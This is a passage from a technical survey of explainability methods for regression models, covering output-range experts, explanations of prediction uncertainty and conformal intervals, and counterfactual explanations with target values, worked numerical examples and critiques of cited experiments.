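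Narrow intervals also contain fewer training examples. This hardly affects IG, but an LRP surrogate has to learn each expert from data, and the range of interest often has the fewest examples. The face dataset, for instance, contains mostly young people, so the surrogate had relatively few old faces to learn the top range from. Once the experts exist, answering another question only requires adding up stored attributions with different weights, which takes much less computation than retraining a network for each reference value.

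The five datasets provide little evidence about inputs in the lower ranges. For a prediction in the lowest interval, the first range expert produces the whole output, so the IG explanation is the same as the standard one. The average gain over all inputs could therefore be well below the gains in the table. The reported variation for LRP comes from five retraining runs, so it measures how stable the surrogates are, not how the results would change with other models or data.

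The people who designed the method produced all these scores, and they also chose the datasets, the ranges and the test. *XAI 2025*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the work, reports that XpertAI won the best paper award at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. The award reflects the reviewers' opinion of the idea, but it isn't a replication. The wind-turbine experiment would be a good one for another group to repeat, because its known losses don't depend on the ABC score.

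### Other ways to separate the effects

Range experts group effects by the size of the output, while several other methods group them by the inputs. For example, *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) uses *pairwise Shapley values*, which explain each case relative to one other actual case. This can be a random case, one with similar features, or one that an expert would consider comparable. Estate agents already value a home by comparing it with others that resemble it in sale date, location, size and condition. Features that the two homes share get no credit, so many coarse effects drop out. However, the reference value is then the comparable home's predicted price, which the user can't set separately.

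*GRANITE* (2026) divides the feature space into regions, for example with a decision tree, and fills in missing features only with values from the region that contains the case. For a turbine, a region might cover a narrow band of wind speeds, which would come close to the matched baseline that gave the right losses. These regions can also separate two strategies that lead to the same output. For example, a turbine may produce 1,000 kilowatts in moderate wind with perfect alignment or in stronger wind with a fault, but a range expert would put both readings in the same interval.

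*Regional Explanations* (2026) groups cases by which features matter for predicting them. For each case, it measures how much prediction quality changes when a model can't use each feature. Cases with similar results form a group, even if their inputs look different, and the group's average importance serves as the explanation for each member. The user doesn't have to choose output ranges, but the results describe prediction quality rather than amounts of the output, so an operator couldn't use them to find out how many kilowatts are lost to a misalignment.

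A user may also want to know whether there are several strategies to separate in the first place. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) offers an index for this that needs only a dataset of inputs and outputs. It splits the data into regions, either by the output or by one of the inputs, and calculates each input's share of the total sensitivity in each region. For two regions r and s, the index is

H = ½ Σ_i | S_i,r − S_i,s |,

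where S_i,r is the share of input i in region r. With more regions, it averages over all pairs. If price had 80% of the sensitivity among cheap wines and 20% among expensive ones, and region had the rest, H would be ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. This means that 60% of the sensitivity would have to move from one input to the other to make the two profiles equal. An index near zero for a split by output would be a reason not to bother with range experts, although it could still miss a feature whose effect changes sign while its share stays the same.

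## Why the prediction no longer shows the model's uncertainty

Suppose a classifier gives one patient a 0.51 probability of heart disease and another patient 0.99. It predicts heart disease for both, but a doctor can see from the probabilities that the first prediction is much less certain. Now suppose a regression model values two homes at 300,000 dollars each. One is a flat in a block of identical flats, and the model's errors for homes like it have a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars. The other is a converted windmill, and the standard deviation for homes like that is 80,000 dollars. The valuations alone don't show that the windmill's is much less certain.

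The difference matters to a bank that wants to lend 250,000 dollars against each home. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the flat is almost certain to sell for more than the loan, but the windmill has only a 73% chance. A classifier trained to predict whether a home sells for more than 250,000 dollars could output those probabilities.

Attributions of the predicted price don't show the model's uncertainty either. Suppose one feature records whether a building is unusual, and unusual buildings sell for the same price on average but with a wider spread. The feature doesn't affect the predicted price, so its attribution is zero. If a flat and a windmill match on every other feature, they get the same predicted price and the same attributions, even though the windmill's price is less certain.

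### How good the classifier's signal is

The usefulness of a class probability depends on how well calibrated it is. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 belong to the predicted class. Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, describe it as well known that many models are poorly calibrated. Developers can often improve calibration with a calibration set, a set of labelled examples that they did not use for training. They compare the model's probabilities with how often each class occurred in this set, and adjust the probabilities to match.

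That adjustment only helps with inputs that resemble the calibration set. On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier can be extremely confident without good reason. The linear score used earlier, f = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, gives the input (2, 1) a probability of 0.88. At (20, 1) the score is 38 and the probability is within one part in a quadrillion of 1, even if no training example had an x₁ above 3. The probability depends on the distance from the boundary, not on how much training data was nearby. A ReLU network is also linear far enough out in any direction, so its confidence usually grows in the same way.

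Probabilities can also mislead in the middle of the data. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 work on uncertainty in neural networks, explains that a classifier whose boundary is slightly misplaced can give confident probabilities to ambiguous inputs and uncertain ones to clear inputs.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show how certain the estimate is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats an example about a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure about an estimate of 20% because she has little data.

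A regression model's prediction lacks the useful, though not fully reliable, signal of uncertainty that a classifier's prediction provides. To replace it, the developer has to add an uncertainty estimate.

### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

The forecaster's two situations correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, as in a coin toss, and more data of the same sort won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce. The windmill's price probably involves both. Buyers differ in how much they like windmills, so two identical ones could sell for very different prices. And if the training data contained only a few windmills, the model may be wrong about their average price.

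Where the line falls depends on the task. Buyers' tastes are noise to a model that has no information about buyers, but the auction model described earlier had every bid among its inputs, so for that model the same variation was explainable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) therefore assumes a fixed problem setting before it separates the two. It uses the law of total variance, which applies when there are several trained models, each with its own mean μ_m and variance σ_m²:

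total variance = average of σ_m² + variance of μ_m.

The average of the models' variances measures noise, and the variance of their means measures lack of knowledge, because models with enough data should agree. Suppose three models value the windmill at 220,000, 300,000 and 380,000 dollars, each with a standard deviation of 46,000. The total standard deviation is then about 80,000, with a third of the variance coming from noise and the rest from disagreement between the models. The source may not matter to a bank that has to decide today, but it should matter to somebody considering whether to collect data on more windmill sales, because even unlimited data would not bring the standard deviation below about 46,000.

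### Adding an uncertainty estimate to a regression model

One approach is to give the network a second output. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use networks that output a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input, and train them to minimise

L = Σ_n [ log σ²(x_n) + (y_n − μ(x_n))² / σ²(x_n) ],

where y_n is the true value for training example n. A large error makes the fraction large, and a larger variance brings it down again. The logarithm prevents the network from simply giving every input a huge variance. For a single error e, the sum is smallest when σ² = e², so over many similar inputs the best variance is their average squared error.

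Training on the loss L from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues train on squared error first and switch to L later. The same procedure works for an existing network once it has one more output neuron. The predicted variance covers noise in the data but not the model's lack of knowledge. If the training data contained no windmills, nothing in the loss makes the variance large for a windmill.

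An ensemble can estimate the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The developer trains several networks with different random starting weights and uses the variance of their predictions as the estimate. If the networks were trained on thousands of similar flats, their predictions for another flat will mostly be close together, while their predictions for a windmill can differ widely. The predictions can also be close together and all wrong, and each added network requires more computation.

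Conformal prediction works with any model and produces a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, describe the split version. For a 90% interval with 99 calibration homes, it goes as follows:

1. Train the model without using the 99 homes.
2. Predict the price of each of the 99 homes and record the size of the error.
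3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 24,000 dollars.
4. For a new home, report the prediction plus or minus 24,000 dollars.

If the new home comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than 24,000 dollars. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

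But the 90% is an average over all homes, and the flat and the windmill both get the same interval, 276,000 to 324,000 dollars. Suppose 87% of homes are like the flat, 13% are like the windmill, and the errors are normal. The interval then contains the true price for practically all of the flats but for less than a quarter of the windmills, and the overall rate is still 90%. So the simplest conformal intervals don't show which predictions are more uncertain.

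A common improvement is to divide each calibration error by an estimate of the spread for that home. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.7, the interval extends 1.7 times the estimated spread either side of the prediction, which is 8,500 dollars for the flat and 136,000 for the windmill. Another version is to train one model to predict a low quantile of the price and another to predict a high quantile, then use the calibration set to correct the range between them.

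### Two explanations for one prediction

The features responsible for a model's uncertainty estimate can be completely different from those that explain its predicted value. The table shows this for a model with mean 100 + 20x₁ and standard deviation 5 + 15x₂, comparing the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). It also includes the ends of a 95% interval, which are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

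| Quantity explained | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Lower end of the interval | 90.2 | 80.8 | 20 | −29.4 |
| Upper end of the interval | 109.8 | 159.2 | 20 | 29.4 |

All of the rise in the mean comes from x₁, and all of the rise in the standard deviation comes from x₂. A user who saw only the explanation of the mean would conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, although it quadruples the spread.

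The spread is also a real number, so explaining it raises the same difficulties as explaining a regression output. Explaining it requires a reference value, as in "why 20 and not 5?". The unit also matters, since the variance of a price is in squared dollars and the standard deviation is in dollars.

Iversen and colleagues applied SHAP, IG and LRP to the variance output of their network. They tested this on artificial data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the mean and 5 the amount of noise. For each of several groups of 200 test cases, they averaged the sizes of the attributions and checked how many of the five noise features ranked highest. The table gives the proportion found, along with results for two earlier methods, InfoSHAP and CLUE. InfoSHAP trains a separate model to predict the size of the errors and computes its Shapley values. CLUE searches for a similar input with less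 uncertainty and treats the size of each feature's change as its attribution.

| Method | Most uncertain cases | Random cases | Least uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IG on the variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LRP on the variance | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CLUE | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The classifier methods worked almost perfectly here without modification. CLUE failed on cases with little uncertainty, probably because it had little to reduce. InfoSHAP explained boosted decision trees rather than the network, so its lower score may be partly due to the different model.

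Explanations of single cases were much less accurate. On artificial data with this complex kind of noise, SHAP found on average 70% of the noise features per case, InfoSHAP 49%, LRP 41%, IG 38% and CLUE 7%, the same as random guessing. Averaging over 200 cases evidently removes a lot of error, but someone who wants to know why the windmill's price is uncertain has only one case to explain.

Iversen and colleagues also made 500,000 pictures that each contained two handwritten digits. The white digit set the mean of the target, and the grey one set its standard deviation. When they applied LRP to the mean, 96% of the relevance fell on the white digit, and when they applied it to the variance, 94% fell on the grey one. This shows that the two outputs can have separate explanations. However, the network had separate branches for the mean and the variance, which made the separation easier. A network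 that computes both from shared neurons might separate them less cleanly.

The best method also changed with the data. IG had identified the noise features in the table of numbers, but on the pictures it assigned only 38% of its relevance to the grey digit and 62% to the white one. SHAP assigned 54% to the grey digit, although it had been the best method on the tables.

The evidence is weaker for noise that wasn't added deliberately. Iversen and colleagues perturbed the three features that an explanation ranked highest for uncertainty. If the ranking was right, this should have made the model's variance output worse at predicting its squared errors. With SHAP, the correlation between the two fell by 0.17 on a dataset of 13,750 examples. It didn't fall at all on a dataset of 1,599 red wines, where no other method did noticeably better. They attribute this to the small dataset, which is plausible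 because a network has to learn the noise before any method can explain it.

### What makes a conformal interval wide

Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the width of a conformal interval to the features with Shapley values. They retrain the model on every subset of the features, rather than replacing missing features with background values. Each time, they calibrate the model again and record the interval's width for the case in question. With the 12 features of a bike-rental dataset, this takes 4,096 models. For larger problems, they sample orders in which to add the features. In a test with 16 features, sampling 1,000 orders cut the running time to about a tenth.

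Retraining the model without a feature changes what the attribution measures. In the example above, x₁ has no effect on the noise, so an attribution of the variance output gives it no credit. But suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a model retrained without x₁, its effect on the mean becomes part of the noise, which raises the standard deviation at x₂ = 0 from 5 to about 11. Adding x₁ narrows the interval, so x₁ gets a large negative credit. Iversen and colleagues explain how a feature's value affects the predicted noise, while Il Idrissi and colleagues explain how much knowing the feature narrows the interval.

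This probably explains much of what Il Idrissi and colleagues found in a test where five features determined the mean, five others determined the spread, and an eleventh had no effect. The features' importance for the interval's width fell between their importance for the mean and their importance for the variance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that intervals capture more than means and variances do. A simpler reading is that the features that determine the mean also matter for the width because a model without them makes larger errors.

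On concrete-strength data, the features also ranked differently for the interval's width than for the prediction. These experiments used linear models, random forests and boosted trees, which are quick to retrain. Retraining thousands of neural networks would take a lot of computation. The simplest conformal intervals are not worth explaining case by case, because their width, and therefore its attribution, is the same for every input.

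An interval can also be wide because of the cases used to calibrate it. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) divides the calibration cases into clusters with similar features, predictions and estimated spread. It then reduces the weight of the clusters to almost zero, starting with the one least like the case at hand, and keeps each step only if the interval doesn't get wider. It attributes the difference between the original width and the narrowest one to unsuitable calibration cases.

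One example is a seven-year-old used car priced at about 40,300 dollars. With four clusters, the width of its interval fell by 6.4%, from 4,855 to 4,545 dollars. The largest contribution came from a cluster of cars that were on average 19.5 years old and cost about 8,000 dollars. Unlike feature attributions, this result suggests a useful change, which is to calibrate expensive cars separately. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on the number of clusters. It was 23% with six clusters and 19% with eight.

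Some of the reduction may also be an artefact of the method, which only keeps steps that don't widen the interval and so would usually find a reduction even if the clusters were meaningless. On four other datasets, the average widths for random forests and ridge regression fell by 7% to 15%, although the same results list reductions of 1% or less. The share of true values inside the intervals also fell, from 89–91% to 85–87%, against a target of 90%. Yapicioglu and colleagues offer the narrower intervals only as a diagnosis and don't claim that they guarantee coverage.

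Yapicioglu and colleagues also report that the reduction is larger where the model is less stable, with correlations above 0.8 in 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of this follows from the formula for interval width, which multiplies the instability estimate by a number from the calibration set. Less stable predictions therefore have wider intervals, which can shrink by more. When they measured the reduction as a percentage, which cancels the instability estimate, the correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.90.

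### When the attribution itself is uncertain

All these methods explain why a prediction is uncertain. The explanation itself can also be uncertain, even when the networks in an ensemble agree on the prediction. Suppose three networks all value a house at 40,000 dollars above average. Their attributions to its size are 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 dollars, and their attributions to its location are 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 dollars. The standard deviation across the networks is zero for the prediction but about 8,200 dollars for each attribution.

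*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) makes the connection exact. If the attributions R_i of each network add up to its prediction, then

variance of the predictions = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(R_i, R_j),

where the covariances are taken over the networks. In the example, size and location each have a variance of 66.7 (in thousands of dollars, squared), and the covariance between them is −66.7. The sum is 66.7 + 66.7 − 2 × 66.7 = 0. A table of these covariances therefore explains the uncertainty of the prediction and shows, on its diagonal, the uncertainty of every attribution. The method works with LRP or any other attribution method. If the baseline input is not a root point, the covariances add up to the variance of the difference from the baseline, which is another reason to state the baseline. Iversen and colleagues point out that the method needs an ensemble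 and can't explain noise in the data.

Sampling too few reference inputs can make an attribution uncertain even with only one model, as in Merrick and Taly's bike-rental example. More computation would solve that problem, but it would not make three networks' attributions agree.

For image classifiers, *VOICE* (2024) computes several contrastive explanations of the same prediction, each showing why the network chose its class over a different one, and uses the variance at each pixel as the uncertainty of the explanation. A regression model has no other classes to contrast with, so it would need a set of reference values instead. The resulting variance would be hard to interpret, because attributions for different reference values can differ and all be correct, as in the auction example.

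Löfström and colleagues describe Calibrated Explanations, a method for both classification and regression, and then speed it up. For a regression model, it gives the prediction an interval and each feature a weight with its own interval. A home's garden might get a weight of 20,000 dollars, with an interval from 5,000 to 35,000. The prediction and its intervals come from a conformal predictive system, which adds each signed calibration error to the new prediction. With 99 calibration homes, this produces 99 possible prices, whose median corrects the model if its predictions are consistently too high or too low.

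The same list gives the probability that the price is below any threshold the user chooses, and the method can explain this probability instead of the price. This restores the confidence signal that a classifier provides, and the user can set the threshold after training. The bank could use 250,000 dollars and an insurer 400,000, with the same model. The faster version by Löfström and colleagues handles both classification and these threshold probabilities, but gives slightly less detail.

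In its basic form, however, the system adds the same 99 errors to every prediction, so the flat and the windmill would again get the same distribution and the same probability of selling for less than 250,000 dollars. To get different distributions, the user has to scale the errors by an estimate of the spread for each property. The intervals around the feature weights have the same limitation, since the method derives them from the lower and upper bounds of predictions. They also don't show whether another equally accurate network would have given the garden a different weight.

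### Combining the value and its uncertainty

Letzgus and colleagues left open how to combine a prediction and its uncertainty in a single explanation. Iversen and colleagues still produce separate explanations for the two and leave combining them to future work. Calibrated Explanations shows both kinds of information together, but its intervals describe how uncertain the weights are, not which features caused the uncertainty.

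Attributing the two ends of a prediction interval to the features comes closest to explaining the prediction and its uncertainty together. Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the ends as well as the width, and give the example of flood planning, where the upper end of the predicted river level matters more than the middle. For the interval in the earlier table, x₂ gets −29.4 at the lower end and 29.4 at the upper end. Half the sum of these numbers, 0, is the feature's effect on the predicted value. Half their difference, 29.4, is its effect on the distance from the middle to either end. For x₁, these effects are 20 and 0. Two numbers per feature are therefore enough to explain both the prediction and its uncertainty, in the unit of the prediction.

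For a network that outputs a mean and a variance, μ(x) − 1.645σ(x) is an ordinary function of the input. Under a normal distribution, the true value has a 5% chance of falling below this limit. IG or the Shapley value can explain the limit like any other output, without retraining a model on thousands of feature subsets. The limit is about 292,000 dollars for the flat and about 168,000 dollars for the windmill. If they differ only in that the windmill is an unusual building, that feature gets the whole difference of about −123,000 dollars, although it gets nothing in the explanation of the predicted price.

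This works for a user, such as the bank, who knows which end of the range matters. But it has the same faults as the uncertainty estimate it uses. A single network's variance output leaves out the variance due to lack of knowledge, which was two thirds of the windmill's variance in the example with three models. The bank could instead explain a limit based on an ensemble's total variance, but the experiments by Iversen and colleagues and by Il Idrissi and colleagues did not test such a limit. They also did not test whether people make better decisions when they see both explanations.

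## Counterfactual explanations when there is no class to change

An attribution divides up an existing prediction, while a counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would make the model give a specified different output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of 30,000 pounds but would have granted it at 45,000. The applicant can use this to check the bank's records or plan a new application without knowing how the model works.

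### The smallest change

For a classifier, the nearest counterfactual c to an input x is the solution to

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where f gives the predicted class and d measures distance. De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, describe the ideal solution as a point just across the decision boundary. The linear score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 from the first section was 2 at the input (2, 1). By straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual lies just beyond (1.2, 1.4). If d adds up the absolute changes instead, it lies just beyond (1, 1), and only x₁ has to change. Wachter and colleagues prefer this second kind of distance, after dividing each feature's change by its typical spread, because people find it easier to understand a change to one or two features. The user therefore has to choose a distance, but the classifier determines what counts as a different output.

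A counterfactual explanation is usually defined as the smallest change to an input x that gives a new input c with f(c) ≠ f(x). In regression, nearly every c meets this condition. If a model values houses at 2,000 dollars per square metre, an extra thousandth of a square metre raises the price by 2 dollars, and half of that raises it by 1 dollar. There is no smallest change, and very small changes are useless to the owner. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) make this objection to the usual definition in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*. Models built from decision trees are a partial exception because their predictions move in steps. For these models, the smallest change is the one that reaches the nearest step, even if that step is worth only a few dollars.

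Wachter and colleagues' own formula avoids the problem because it includes a target output y′:

λ (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c).

The search minimises this sum and raises the weight λ until f(c) is close enough to y′. It doesn't require classes, and the first experiment was close to a regression task. A network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The predicted grades were on a scale where 0 is average, and the target was 0. One student with a predicted grade of 0.17 would have had a prediction of 0 with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. A Black student with a predicted grade of −0.77 would have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and would also have had to be white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

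The experiment also showed how much the distance measure matters. When Wachter and colleagues didn't scale the features, the search gave one student an impossible grade-point average of 8.4. Classifiers have the same difficulty, but regression adds the difficulty of choosing a target output.

### Bands, intervals and target values

A user can specify a sufficiently different output in several ways. The table shows each one for a house with a predicted price of 200,000 dollars.

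| Condition | Predictions that qualify | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | Everything except 200,000 | None worth asking |
| Tolerance band of ±20,000 | Below 180,000 or above 220,000 | What would make a noticeable difference? |
| Target interval | 230,000 to 250,000 | What would move the house into this price range? |
| Target value | 240,000 | What would make it worth 240,000? |

De and colleagues use a tolerance band, f(x) ± λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the target variable and λ is here a tolerance that the user sets. In their example, a house is worth 10,000 dollars, σ is 10 and λ is 100, so predictions below 9,000 or above 11,000 count as counterfactuals. A realistic λ would be much smaller, since hardly any house would be 100 standard deviations away. Linking the band to σ provides a default, but the spread of the data gives little information about which differences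 matter to the user. A symmetric band can also produce a counterfactual that lowers the price when the owner wants to raise it. De and colleagues therefore allow different tolerances on the two sides, or changes in one direction only.

A target interval gives the user more control. In the R package *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023), a counterfactual is valid if its prediction lies in the interval. Otherwise, the package measures how far the prediction is from the interval. One of the package's three methods, MOC, already worked for regression. It searches for a set of counterfactuals that trade off validity, closeness, plausibility and the number of changed features.

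The other two methods needed changes. WhatIf returns the most similar real case with a different class, so Dandl and colleagues changed it to return the most similar real case with a prediction in the interval. NICE starts from a similar real case and copies its feature values into the original, one at a time, until the prediction qualifies. For classifiers, it starts only from cases that the model classified correctly. A regression prediction is almost never exactly right, so the user has to decide how large an error is acceptable in the starting case.

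Dandl and colleagues demonstrate NICE on a model that predicts the concentration of retinol (vitamin A) in a person's blood. The model predicted 343 nanograms per millilitre for one person, and they looked for changes that would raise the prediction to at least 500. A plot of the model's predictions showed that a higher level of beta-carotene would be enough, while a change in age alone would make no difference. The method ignores causal relationships, so these results apply only to the prediction and can't establish that more beta-carotene would raise this person's actual retinol.

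Sorting the outputs into bins would restore the classifier's definition of a counterfactual as a change of class, but *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) points out that binning leaves no way to search for counterfactuals within a bin. Someone with a credit score of 610 who wants to reach 690 would get no answer if both scores fell in the same bin.

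### When a slightly larger change is much further away

Tolerance bands have a less obvious weakness, which Spooner and colleagues call a threshold robustness issue. Suppose the model values the 200,000-dollar house at 219,500 dollars with an extension of 10 square metres, and the prediction stays the same until the extension reaches 60 square metres, where it jumps to 225,000. An owner who asks for an increase of at least 19,000 dollars gets the 10-square-metre extension, but asking for at least 20,000 makes the extension six times as large. Spooner and colleagues point out that there is no way to know in advance which threshold is better.

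A bank's classifier can behave the same way if the bank moves its cut-off. But the cut-off is part of the bank's decision, so an applicant who narrowly misses it is refused, whereas the owner probably chose 20,000 just because it is a round number.

Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with a potential, a smooth score for each possible output:

ρ(y) = z² exp(−z²), with z = (y − f(q)) / w.

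Here q is the original input, y is the prediction for a candidate, and w is a width in the unit of the output. The potential is zero at the original prediction, rises to its maximum of 1/e at a distance of w, and then falls again. It therefore favours outputs that are neither too close to the original nor too far from it. For the house, with w = 20,000, it gives these values:

| Prediction | z | Potential |
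|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 210,000 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 219,500 | 0.975 | 0.37 |
| 220,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 225,000 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 240,000 | 2 | 0.07 |

The potential is symmetric, so 180,000 scores the same as 220,000, but one-sided versions exist for users who only want an increase or a decrease. In the extension example, 219,500 now scores higher than 225,000, so falling 500 dollars short of 220,000 no longer rules out the smaller extension.

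With potentials, the answer still jumps, but at a different point, so Spooner and colleagues' claim that potentials resolve the threshold problem is a little too strong. Once w exceeds about 22,200, the prediction of 225,000 scores higher and the answer switches to the large extension. The potential also takes no account of the input. Every extension from 10 to just under 60 square metres has the same predicted price and the same score, so finding the smallest one requires a separate penalty or limit on changes to the features, which their method allows. The user must still choose w, and because the potential peaks at f(q) ± w, this amounts to choosing a target value with a soft tolerance around it.

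### How hard the search is

Spooner and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any input gives an output in the target set is NP-complete, so no search method is likely to be fast for every model. Checking a proposed counterfactual takes only one run of the model, but with every known method, finding one or proving that none exists can take impractically long in the worst case. Even finding a point where small steps along the gradient stop improving the potential is CLS-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in a class with no known fast general algorithm. Finding the best counterfactual is at least as hard.

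These results concern worst cases, and the first also applies to classifiers. But a classifier's user can pick the target from a short list of classes, while a regression user can easily ask for a number that the model never produces.

Spooner and colleagues search for counterfactuals with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the outputs found so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. They fit this statistical model to f rather than to the potential, so they can reuse the outputs for a question with a different w. With unlimited tries, the search is certain to approach the best counterfactual, even for models without gradients.

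The method was tested on a model that predicts the duration of New York taxi trips. The original trip carried one passenger 0.41 kilometres on a Monday at 10 a.m. The search could add up to two passengers, shift the day or hour by up to two, and change the distance within limits.

| Requested change in duration | Features allowed to change | Changes found | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
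| +10% | 3 | 0.31 km shorter | +10.1% |
| +20% | 1 | 2.16 km longer | +19.6% |
| +20% | 2 | 1.12 km longer, two days later | +19.5% |
| +50% | 3 | 2.45 km longer, one day later, one hour earlier | +50.0% |
| +100% | All | 3.89 km longer, two more passengers, two days and one hour later | +57.9% |

The model never predicts double the duration within these limits, as Spooner and colleagues confirmed by brute force. The last row is still useful because it shows how far the prediction can go.

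The strangest result is in the first row, where asking for 10% more time gives a shorter distance, while asking for 20% more gives a longer one. Spooner and colleagues suggest traffic or location as possible reasons. Round trips could also explain it if the model measures distance straight from pick-up to drop-off, because they can take a long time and end close to where they started. Whatever the cause, a small increase in the target reversed the recommended change in a real model, even though the method used a potential instead of a threshold.

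### Making a face look older

Images add another problem, because tiny changes to many pixels, invisible to people, can greatly alter a network's output. These adversarial changes could reach almost any target value without explaining anything. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) addresses this with diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step.

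The first method, AC-RE, adjusts the pixels. Before each prediction, it adds noise to the picture and then removes the noise with the diffusion model, which filters out most invisible patterns. A final step keeps the areas that changed most and blends them into the original picture. The second method, Diff-AE-RE, encodes the picture as two sets of numbers, one for general content and one for fine detail. It adjusts only the content set and then generates a new picture from both.

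Both methods minimise (r(c) − ỹ)², where r(c) is the network's prediction for the changed picture and ỹ is the reference value, used as a target. They stop when the prediction is within 0.05 of ỹ. Ha and Bender scale ages to run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 would be five years if 1 stands for 100. They chose this tolerance partly because it is similar to the networks' own error, which is sensible. Diff-AE-RE also has a small penalty for changing the content code. AC-RE has no distance penalty, because adding one prevented the predicted value from changing enough.

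The first test used artificial pictures of a small red square, and the network predicted how red the square was. AC-RE came closer to the right colour than Diff-AE-RE, with an average error of 0.13 compared with 0.167. It also changed the background less (0.012 compared with 0.032).

The main test used CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The target age was 80 for people labelled young and 10 for people labelled old. Ha and Bender's table includes two versions of ACE, the classifier method that AC-RE adapts. ACE only had to change "young" to "old" or the reverse.

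| Measure | AC-RE | Diff-AE-RE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a second age network | 0.260 | 0.184 | – |
| FID, a measure of realism (lower is better) | 30.9 | 26.7 | 1.45–2.08 |
| Faces still recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% | 99.6% |
| Facial similarity to the original | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 | 2.94–3.20 |

Ha and Bender conclude that sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few attributes, are harder to find for regression models. A classifier's counterfactual only has to cross the decision boundary, while their regression counterfactuals had to reach a target value. The realism, recognition and similarity scores fit this conclusion, but the number of changed attributes doesn't, because AC-RE changed fewer than either version of ACE.

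AC-RE's low number may be misleading, though. When a second, separately trained network estimated ages for AC-RE's edited faces, its estimates differed from the first network's by 0.26 on average, or 26 years if 1 stands for 100. Some of AC-RE's changes therefore probably moved the first network's estimate without making the face look much older or younger. Diff-AE-RE changed more of the face, but the two networks' estimates for its edited faces were closer together.

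Much of the difficulty also comes from the choice of targets. Making a young face look 80 requires a large change whatever kind of model estimates the age, while a target five years above the prediction might require only a few wrinkles. A fairer comparison would set the target just beyond the age at which the classifier switches from "young" to "old". As it stands, the experiment shows that distant targets require large changes and that regression users can choose such targets.

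The counterfactuals were good at exposing questionable cues. To make young people look old, Diff-AE-RE often added glasses or earrings. Ha and Bender tested the effect of glasses by adding them to a set of portraits with an image editor. The predicted age rose by seven years on average, by at least about five, and by eleven in one case. The effect appeared larger for men. The editor redrew the whole area around the eyes, which matters for age even without glasses, so redrawing it without adding glasses would have been a useful control. Still, an average shift of seven years is large, and the counterfactuals led to a test that is easy to understand.

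As with range experts, the features that matter can depend on the part of the output range, which a single flip from "young" to "old" would not show. In an example with only one face, the network estimated that the person was 20. For a target of 40, Diff-AE-RE mainly added an earring, with smaller changes to the smile and nose. For 60, it changed the shape of the jaw and neck, thinned the hair and added wrinkles. For 80, it made the lips and eyebrows thinner.

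### Forecasts

A forecast usually consists of several future values, so a counterfactual needs a target for each. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023) let the user set a lower and an upper bound for every future step. In their example, a shop has 14 days of sales data and wants the forecast for the next 12 days to follow a rising band. Their algorithm, ForecastCF, uses gradients to alter the past sales until the forecast lies inside the band, ignoring any day whose forecast is already inside it.

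The result describes a different sales history, and the shop still has to work out how it could have produced one. Wang and colleagues suggest marketing campaigns for the days with higher sales and price rises for those with lower sales. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, changes outside influences such as advertising instead. The search minimises

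Σ w_t (target_t − forecast_t)² + λ d(changed influences, original influences),

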